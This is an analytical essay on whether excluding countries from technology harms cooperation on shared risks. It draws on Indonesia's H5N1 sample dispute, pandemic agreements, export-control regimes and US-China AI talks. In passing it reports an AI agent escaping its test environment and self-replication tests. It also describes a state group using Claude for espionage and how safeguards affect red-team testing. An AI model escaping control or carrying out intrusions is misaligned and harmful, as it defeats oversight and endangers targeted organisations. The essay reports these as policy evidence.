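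For about 50 years, countries had sent flu samples for free to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories looked for new strains, a WHO committee chose which ones to vaccinate against, and manufacturers made the vaccine. Garrett and Fidler (2007), in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, put typical output at 250 to 300 million doses a year, mostly for people in rich countries. Poorer countries supplied viruses but could expect little vaccine in a pandemic.

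### Indonesia stops sending samples

The strain was H5N1, which killed up to 70 per cent of the people it infected in some outbreaks but did not spread easily from person to person. Scientists feared a mutation would make it more contagious. Indonesia found its first human cases in July 2005 and at first sent specimens to WHO-linked laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong.

Indonesian officials explained why they had withheld H5N1 viruses in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues, 2008). Several of their complaints, summarised in CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), were about professional courtesy. They said foreign scientists had presented analyses of Indonesian viruses without asking, or had offered Indonesians co-authorship only when the paper was nearly finished.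 Then, in late 2006, a journalist confirmed that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given the WHO network. WHO had promised in its March 2005 guidance that samples would not leave the network without the supplying country's permission.

Indonesia's government decided in January 2007 to stop sending virus samples to the WHO, which had received none since the end of 2006. When it announced the decision on 7 February, it also announced a deal with the American company Baxter, which would develop a vaccine from the Indonesian strains and help the country manufacture it, according to Time's *A New Flu Fight*.

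Indonesia never completely stopped sharing samples, but it did not return to routine sharing. It sent some in May 2007, which an official called "a donation, a courtesy" in WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*, and more in September from two fatal cases in Bali. Talks in November 2007 failed, and in mid-2008 Indonesian officials were still defending the refusal in print.

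Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples is the best evidence so far for premise 4, that lost trust reduces cooperation. The government withheld samples that mattered for other people's safety, gave unequal treatment as its reason, and said what would make it resume sharing. It had other motives too. The Baxter deal gave Indonesia a commercial interest in controlling its strains, and the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, became popular at home for standing up to foreigners.

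The case supports premise 3 much less. Indonesia wanted the vaccine because it believed the warnings, and it did not conclude that bird flu was a Western invention. But distrust did spread beyond the original complaint. In a 2008 book, Supari suggested that the United States might use the samples to develop biological weapons.

Indonesia expected to be priced out of the vaccine or to be among the last to receive it, but nobody had formally excluded it. Its position was therefore closer to that of a bank left out of Project Glasswing than to that of a Russian whose Claude account was closed.

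### Who owns a virus?

Indonesia based its refusal on what came to be called viral sovereignty, the idea that a country has sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory and can decide who gets them. It took the principle from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that requires foreigners to get a country's consent and agree terms with it before using its genetic resources.

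Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, doubts that the treaty fits virus samples. Its drafters wanted to stop foreign companies from profiting from plants and animals that local people had looked after, often for generations. Indonesians had done nothing to cultivate H5N1 and were trying to get rid of it.

The United States and the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, relied instead on the International Health Regulations, a treaty on disease outbreaks that came into force in June 2007. It requires governments to give the WHO "public health information" about possible international emergencies. The United States took this to include samples, since the WHO can hardly assess a new virus without them, while Indonesia took it to cover only facts. The drafting history favors Indonesia's reading, because an earlier version mentioned "materials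 and samples" separately from information, and the negotiators dropped that passage.

Fidler sets out both readings and thinks that which one is correct may have mattered less than who had the samples. In May 2007, the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, passed a resolution reaffirming both countries' duties under the health regulations and their sovereign rights over biological resources. The Assembly also asked the director-general to work on a vaccine stockpile and fairer distribution. Fidler observes that this showed that withholding samples was useful.

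### The critics' reply

Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including Indonesians. Most human cases since January 2006 had occurred there, as had a worrying family cluster in which seven people died. If the virus had begun to spread easily between people, the first sign might well have appeared in Indonesian samples. Garrett and Fidler call the refusal distressing and potentially dangerous, and note that the 1918 flu pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

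They also accept that Indonesia had a point. More than 5 billion people had little prospect of a vaccine, however many samples Jakarta sent. They proposed that rich countries and the larger Asian economies pay for a stockpile of over 500 million doses in Hong Kong. An offer of $18 million to help six developing countries build up vaccine production had already failed to change Indonesia's mind.

No H5N1 pandemic followed, so nobody can say how much the missing samples mattered. The Indonesian official who described the May shipment as a courtesy also said it was enough to check for mutations. But taking a risk can be reckless even if no disaster follows, and the Indonesian government risked the lives of people in other countries as well as those of its own citizens.

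### The 2011 Framework

The dispute ended in a bargain in May 2011, when the World Health Assembly unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The 2009 swine flu pandemic had strengthened Indonesia's case, because rich countries had bought most of the early vaccine in advance.

Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that use the WHO's network pay for the privilege. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* gives the companies' combined contribution as $28 million a year. A company that receives virus samples also signs a contract. Under the standard terms in WHO's *SMTA 2*, makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list, which includes donating at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO as they produce it.

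If factories produced as much vaccine as Garrett and Fidler describe, a tenth of it would be 25 to 30 million doses, or about one dose for every 170 to 200 people they thought had little protection. Factories would probably make more in a pandemic, but some companies could choose other commitments instead. *The 2011 PIPF*, an academic critique, argues that the Framework did not address the underlying inequality in vaccine production and purchasing, and that the WHO should have expanded its plan to increase supply.

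That criticism is fair, but the Framework made vaccine sharing a contractual duty, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation treaty's promise of shared technology depends on governments' goodwill. Under the Framework, a flu vaccine manufacturer signs a contract to provide a stated share of its production before it knows when the next pandemic will come.

### A pandemic agreement that nobody can sign yet

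The 2011 Framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, extends the same bargain to other pathogens. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against, and 11 abstained, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*.

Article 12 recognises states' sovereign right over their biological resources, as Indonesia had wanted, and puts the sharing of pathogens and benefits "on an equal footing" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. It would donate at least half of that and offer the rest for sale at affordable prices.

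The negotiators left the details to an annex that they still haven't agreed on. They missed their May 2026 deadline, and the assembly gave them another year. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains that the agreement can't open for signature until the annex is agreed, and then needs 60 ratifications to come into force.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the main disagreements over sharing pathogens and their benefits. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would oblige users of pathogens to share benefits from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries object that heavy obligations on early research would slow it and tempt companies to get samples elsewhere. The Africa Group wants pathogens and raw data to stay with the countries or regions that supply them,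 while the EU wants to build on existing laboratories and databases.

Neither side had moved far by November. At the opening of that month's talks, Pakistan said countries would share quickly "when they can see what comes back", and Indonesia, speaking for a group of 33 countries, said nobody wanted to depend on charity (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). On 13 November the negotiating countries recommitted to finishing the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

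James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for wider access to medicines, thinks countries demanding benefits are wrong to rely on withholding pathogens. Companies can often get them elsewhere, he argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026). Brazil's experience with the Zika virus supports his argument. Its laws on sharing biological material delayed foreign access to samples in 2016, but *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts that the terms stopped mattering once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could collect their own.

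A country gains less leverage from withholding a virus when other countries have it too. Suppose, for illustration, that each country with the virus independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing to share it. Access is then blocked half the time if one country has the virus, but only about 3 per cent of the time if five do. Indonesia had leverage because so many of the human cases were there. Love proposes that governments impose the obligation when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product, because every manufacturer needs that approval, wherever it got the virus.

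### The Australia Group

Countries that object to export controls on chemical and biological goods have never had anything as useful as virus samples to withhold. In the 1980s, United Nations investigators looking into Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran found that Iraq had bought ingredients and equipment from Western countries. In response, 15 governments began coordinating their export controls in 1985, with Australia as chair. The Australia Group now has 42 member states and the EU, and has covered biological weapons since 1991. It keeps common lists of sensitive chemicals, germs and equipment, and each member decides for itself whether to license a sale. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) gives its history.

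Critics say the Australia Group's export controls break promises its members made in two treaties. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise the fullest possible exchange of materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Yet a member of the group can refuse to sell a fermenter to a country that has joined both conventions and kept their rules. The group's members reply that they restrict only trade that could contribute to weapons. Iran has been among the harshest critics, although such controls might have protected its soldiers from Iraqi chemical weapons if introduced a few years earlier.

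During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned countries argued that Article XI would prohibit barriers to trade in chemicals. The Australia Group kept its controls, and nearly all the objectors joined the convention anyway and accepted inspections. It probably helped that the convention bans chemical weapons for everyone and sends inspectors to American factories as well as Indian ones. The objectors also had little to gain by staying out, because the convention itself restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members.

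### Talks on checking for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain facilities and accept visits. Export controls were one of the main disputes. The Arms Control Association lists nine countries that demanded a panel able to overturn refusals to export biotechnology: China, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Mexico, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Western governments refused to let a panel overrule their licensing decisions. By early 2001, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, Iran and some other non-aligned countries opposed the continued existence of export control groups like the Australia Group.

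The record doesn't show that resentment of export controls killed the protocol. When the chairman produced a compromise text in 2001, the non-aligned countries split. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported at the time that Brazil, Chile and South Africa welcomed the text, while China, Iran, Pakistan and Libya were more critical. In July the United States rejected the protocol. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets, and it feared that the protocol would put its export controls at risk. Nine years later the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the situation inside his own government had also contributed to the failure, according to Dando and Whitby (2025).

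At the review conference later that year, Iran, China, India and Pakistan again asked for a way to overturn export refusals. But according to NTI, an American security organisation, the non-aligned countries also wanted to keep discussing how to strengthen the convention, while the United States strongly opposed resuming the negotiations. The dispute over exports used up time and goodwill, and it gave the United States one more reason to oppose them. Even so, the largest loss of cooperation came from the United States, which was itself restricting exports.

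Governments can evidently resent export controls and still apply them. Mexico joined the Australia Group in 2013 and India in 2018, though both had demanded the panel. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to have export controls, and Brockmann finds that most countries that have introduced them since then use some version of the Australia Group's lists. Yet China tabled UN resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that many governments understood as criticism of export control groups, and all three passed. Kazakhstan voted for all of them while formally following the Australia Group's rules.

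| Dispute | What the excluded side could hold back | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu samples | Viruses from the worst-affected country | Disrupted surveillance, then a bargain in 2011 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Consent to the annex | The agreement cannot open for signature |
| Chemical exports | Membership of the convention | Nearly all objectors joined |
| Biological exports | Consent to inspections | Slower talks, which the United States then ended |

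### What excluded countries could withhold on AI

Exclusion did the most harm where the excluded country had something that others needed and couldn't get elsewhere. Few of the places missing from the American companies' lists are in that position on AI. Ethiopia has a reasonable complaint about Claude, but it has no frontier developer, and its absence from talks on AI risk would barely change the danger to anyone else. Russia could help catch criminals who use AI to break into foreign computers, but it gave little such help before these restrictions.

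China is the exception, because only Beijing can order DeepSeek or Moonshot to stop a training run or improve a model's safeguards. This gives China a stronger position than Indonesia had. The Chinese authorities would also probably be the first to know if a model escaped control inside a Chinese laboratory, so the 2026 channel between the United States and China depends on Beijing's willingness to report it.

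Test results give China less leverage, at least for now. British and American testers could assess Kimi K3 without Chinese help because its weights were public, much as American researchers could study Zika once it reached Puerto Rico. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, Beijing's test results would become more valuable to everyone else, and threatening to withhold them would give it more leverage.

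Incident reports could come from almost anywhere. When someone misuses a hosted model, its developer has a record of the requests and may not need a foreign government to explain what happened. The developer of an open-weight model has no such record when a bank runs the model on its own machines, so outsiders depend on the bank or its regulator to tell them. If geofencing pushes more users towards open models, more failures will be visible only to local authorities. A refusal to report those failures would also be hard to notice. The WHO knew that Indonesia had stopped sharing virus samples because the parcels stopped arriving, but a ministry that reports no AI incidents may have had none.

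Some countries whose people can use every American model have more leverage than most countries the lists exclude. Limits on AI chips depend on customs officers in Malaysia and Singapore, and on the Netherlands, where one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The June 2026 ban covered Dutch citizens too. The Dutch government had many reasons to keep cooperating, but it could do far more damage by stopping than Ethiopia could.

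Governments may also withhold information because they expect to suffer for sharing it. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A regulator in Nairobi who finds that a local gang has used Claude to attack a hospital might reasonably wonder whether reporting it would bring help or get Kenyan accounts closed.

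## Unofficial and official talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, even though American companies had kept their leading models from users in China for years. If lost trust reduces cooperation on AI risk, as premise 4 holds, the agreement should have been harder to reach. How far it counts against the premise depends on why the two governments made it and how much each gave up.

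### How unofficial talks reach governments

In Track II talks, experts and former officials from rival countries meet without authority to commit their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials. Because nobody is negotiating, a retired general can concede a point without his old ministry having to defend it.

Ideas from these meetings reach governments mostly through the participants, who brief officials when they get home, and some of whom later take government jobs. This works much better when the people in power know the participants and want to listen.

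The classic example of unofficial talks is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake sensors to detect secret underground tests, so that a test ban would need fewer foreign inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

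Pugwash gradually had more success with missile defence. American participants argued in the 1960s that defences would only push each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument as late as 1967, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists some of the credit in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), though the cost of the systems also mattered.

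Throughout this period the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists kept coming anyway.

### The AI dialogues

The best-known unofficial talks on advanced AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convene them. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants, mainly senior scientists and governance experts, sign a statement at the end.

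| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023 | Developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to register powerful models |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, launches serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
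| Venice, September 2024 | National safety authorities that report incidents to one another and prepare for emergencies together |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it, and red lines that outsiders can verify |

The Venice and Shanghai meetings took place after OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China, and Chinese scientists continued to sign warnings much like those of their Western colleagues. This is weak evidence against premise 3, which implies that exclusion should have made them doubt the danger. The evidence is weak because Chinese scientists who think the danger is an American invention are unlikely to attend.

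The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants are closer to government and have included Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The dialogue has produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which matters because two governments could sign the same statement while meaning different things by "human control."

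Two studies from 2025 looked for topics the two countries could usefully discuss. Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared more than 40 government and company documents in their original languages. They found considerable overlap in concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether outsiders can understand how they work. Ben Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined whether working together on shared concerns could give away secrets. They judged verification methods and shared protocols to be among the safer choices. Neither study shows whether officials would agree, and governments probably sound most alike in published policy documents.

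### What got in the way

Travel restrictions have obstructed contact between researchers more visibly than restrictions on models have. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because many researchers had trouble getting US visas. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets or be detained. The first four International Dialogues all met outside the United States.

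Participants do complain about the wider rivalry. At an event before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Fu Ying said that worsening relations between the two countries were hurting efforts to manage the risks just as the science was advancing. Tsinghua CISS, her old centre, has since warned that competition could overshadow the official dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims. It also faults Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda, which left the Americans to propose many of the topics.

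Model bans rarely come up in public accounts of these talks. A senior Chinese scientist can usually find a way to try ChatGPT, and a former diplomat discussing nuclear command doesn't need it. But participants normally agree not to quote one another, so private complaints about access may never have become public.

There are signs of goodwill too. After the September summit, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, reported on conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and core participants in Track II. It concluded that the prospects for cooperation looked better than they had a few months earlier. State-affiliated media have reasons to sound hopeful around a summit, but the account could just as easily have blamed American restrictions for a lack of progress.

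### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Official talks on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in November 2023. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a way to manage security risks. China saw it more as one of several efforts to steady the relationship, as climate talks had been.

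The Chinese government said that in Geneva it had stated its "stern position" on American restrictions and suppression in AI, by which it mainly meant the chip controls. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

The one substantive result of that period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. Experts had discussed the subject for years in Track II talks, but the request may have come from inside the US government without their help.

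The statement did not provide for inspections, and neither country was planning to give a computer control of its nuclear weapons. Still, it was the first time China had said this jointly with the United States, and it came about four months after OpenAI's block.

### How talks resumed in 2026

The Trump administration did not take up the dialogue in 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who says that he urged the incoming team to continue it, but that they were "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem very interested. He says this changed within weeks in spring 2026. The article also cites officials who said that alarm in both capitals over Claude Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

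Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China announced afterwards that the two countries would start a dialogue on AI, but gave no date, and the United States made no similar announcement at the time, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By 21 July the two sides were planning to meet in September, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported. For part of June, the United States had barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which changed little for people in China because Anthropic already excluded them.

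The first dialogue took place in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News reported that Vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. Both are their countries' chief trade negotiators, whereas security officials and diplomats had run the meeting in Geneva.

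On 26 September the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American fact sheet, in which the White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" instead. Both governments said the next round would be in November.

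### Did the November round take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a November round by early December. Bessent had raised expectations on 10 November by saying that Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

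The leaders met for an hour on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The account does not mention a round of the dialogue. Five days later, in an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month. The officials may have postponed it, or met without announcing it.

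Bessent reported one new agreement from Shenzhen. He said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But the Chinese account contains only the general phrase about human control, so the evidence for the promise is one side's description of a private conversation. It also isn't clear what counts as a "major" operation, or whether a commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved".

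### What the sequence says about premise 4

American restrictions and joint statements on AI risk have alternated for three years.

| Restriction | What the two governments did next |
|---|---|
| October 2023: the US tightens its chip controls | November 2023: both sign the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm from AI |
| July 2024: OpenAI blocks API traffic from China | November 2024: statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
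| September 2025: Anthropic's ownership rule | May 2026: agreement to hold talks, as announced by China |
| June 2026: US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | September 2026: first dialogue and incident channel |
| 16 November 2026: the US announces its chip rule on remote access | 19 November 2026: friendly meeting in Shenzhen |

This rules out a strong version of premise 4, in which a government shut out of American technology refuses to discuss AI risk with Americans. Washington announced the chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead anyway. A weaker version remains possible, in which exclusion delayed the talks or made them less substantive, because nobody can observe what Beijing would have agreed to if its citizens had been able to use Claude.

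Exclusion also explains the timing of official talks poorly, because it was in place both in 2025, when there were none, and in 2026, when there were some. If Sullivan is right, there were no talks in 2025 because Washington lacked interest, which means that the country imposing the restrictions was the one that stopped talking, as with the biological weapons protocol.

I think Beijing's conduct in other disputes is better evidence than the dates alone. China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military meetings with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It halted talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. So the Chinese government does suspend safety talks over grievances and says why, but it has not done so over models or chips. It agreed to resume the climate talks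 in November 2022, about five weeks after the United States imposed its first sweeping chip controls.

A weakness of that comparison is that Beijing may have had less reason to walk out of AI talks because there were hardly any for most of the period.

### Fear, trade and the two leaders

Sullivan and the officials around him favour shared fear as the explanation for the talks, and the timing fits. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, and by mid-May the two governments were discussing a channel. By then, Anthropic's warning no longer depended entirely on its own word. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that models including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and programmers can check a flaw for themselves. It expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon, which would give each government a reason to worry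 about accidents and thefts in the other's country.

If fear brought the United States and China together, withholding Mythos may have helped, since Anthropic kept it from most Americans too. But an open release might have alarmed Beijing just as much, and probably more.

Fear could motivate talks without trust in American motives. Before the September talks, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they predicted even tighter controls (Asia Times, 2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Premise 2, that people abroad read exclusion as self-interest, may well describe how Beijing sees the United States, but Beijing still attended the talks.

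Trade is another possible explanation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that trade negotiators led the first dialogue and that the governments announced the channel alongside tariff cuts, coal purchases and a two-month extension of their trade truce. AI safety may therefore have been an easy item to include in a larger deal. The United States had also loosened some restrictions around the May summit, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. If Beijing was responding to better access, the sequence would suggest that it cooperated in exchange for access, and would offer little evidence about whether it would cooperate while excluded.

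I doubt that access to chips explains much of the dialogue. AsiaOne quotes Bessent complaining of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, so the concession was apparently worth little to Beijing by the autumn. The Next Web observed after the May summit that chips and rare earths, the metals that China restricts in return, were part of the same negotiations but "did not move together". Calm trade relations probably made the dialogue possible, but they were probably not offered in exchange for it.

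The leaders also had personal reasons, since they planned four meetings in 2026 and needed something to announce at each. In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible "deliverable" for Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). But George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was much simpler to advance than AI. Leaders who only wanted an announcement could have chosen farm trade instead.

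All three most likely mattered, with fear putting AI on the agenda and the trade truce giving officials a place to discuss it. None of them requires Beijing to have forgiven the restrictions.

### Is the agreement too thin to count?

Neither government made any measurable concessions in September. Neither limited training runs, admitted inspectors, or changed its rules on who may use its models. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

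The channel is mostly undefined. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said what kind of incident would trigger it. Nearly two months later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It isn't clear, for example, whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about an incident like the one Tsinghua CISS describes, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face.

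A government can also refuse to answer on a channel that already exists. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Distrust made the channel fail when it was needed, and nobody could have seen this from the years of routine contact beforehand.

An agreement that requires so little of both governments is weak evidence about whether exclusion has harmed cooperation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a channel if exclusion had done no harm, and a 60 per cent chance if it had done some. Someone who began with even odds should still put the chance of harm at 43 per cent after seeing the agreement. If the agreement had involved inspections of data centres, and its chances had been 30 per cent without harm and 5 per cent with it, the same person should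 put the chance of harm at 14 per cent.

In the more demanding agreement that Yuyuan Tantian describes, the two sides would first settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, with some consequence for a government that fails to report. They would also bring more countries into the discussion. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short in September and that November was meant for specifics. If the talks fail on these points and Beijing names American restrictions as the reason, that will be the first good case for premise 4 in AI.

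### Who can test whose models

Bessent hopes to exchange methods for testing models, and exclusion directly hinders testing, regardless of motives. The British and American institutes needed no permission from Moonshot or Beijing to assess Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, because the model's weights were public. Testers with the weights can also try to remove a model's safeguards and repeat an experiment as often as they like, without the developer watching.

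Chinese testers can't do the same with America's strongest models, such as Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini, which are closed. They can test the open-weight models that American companies publish. In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University tested whether two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves onto another machine.

Chinese bodies have had some access to closed models. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed American closed models alongside Chinese ones. This assessment came before Anthropic's ownership rule and identity checks, so the same work would probably be harder now, at least on Claude.

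Even a Chinese tester who gets access reaches only the public version of the model, with every safeguard on. The July assessment compared Kimi K3 with American models that had some safeguards switched off, which only the American companies could supply. Suppose a model can carry out an attack in six of ten attempts, but its safeguards block 99 requests in 100. If each attempt is independent, a tester needs about 4 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success with the safeguards off, and about 500 with the public version. The company would probably close the account long before the tester made 500 attempts.

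At the Paris event in 2025, Fu Ying argued that China's open models gave everyone a better chance of finding problems and that secrecy among the American tech giants made people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals can use open models too, but according to the BBC, he agreed that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

The United States does not keep its AI models only from China. The White House withheld new models from Britain's AI Security Institute for part of the autumn, and companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights. But Britain has regained access, and no public arrangement gives a Chinese institute anything comparable. The imbalance extends to closed Chinese models. Americans can generally use them over the internet, and Beijing's October draft would not change that.

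This could matter a good deal once the incident channel is in use. If Beijing reported that Kimi K3 had developed a dangerous behavior, American testers could run the downloaded model to check the report. If Washington reported the same about Mythos, Chinese officials would have to take its word or ask for evidence that Anthropic might not want to share. They might also suspect, with no way to check, that Washington had reported only part of the problem.

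The two countries can compare test methods without sharing any models. They could agree on a set of tests, run them on their own systems and exchange the results, though each would have to trust the other's laboratory. At present, China would have to do most of the trusting, because Americans can check the open Chinese models themselves.

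## Terms that could make access limits acceptable abroad

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but this restriction failed to keep out a Chinese state-sponsored group, the kind of user that best justifies such a restriction. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from finding weak points to sorting stolen data, and that a few of the break-ins succeeded.

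Premise 5 is that the gains from exclusion don't make up for the cooperation lost. One failure doesn't prove this, since the country list may have stopped many weaker groups that nobody heard about. But Anthropic was able to catch the spies because it hosts the model and handles every request, and it could have done both without a country list.

The better argument for restriction is that it gives defenders a head start. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reported that about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If, for illustration, defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 47 per cent after six months and 72 per cent after twelve. A bank without access can't use such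 a model on its own software until the head start is over, though it benefits when a partner repairs software they both use.

Access limits are therefore most useful when they keep attackers out and let defenders in, wherever they live. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis caused by AI, and weakens the evidence and trust the country would need during one.

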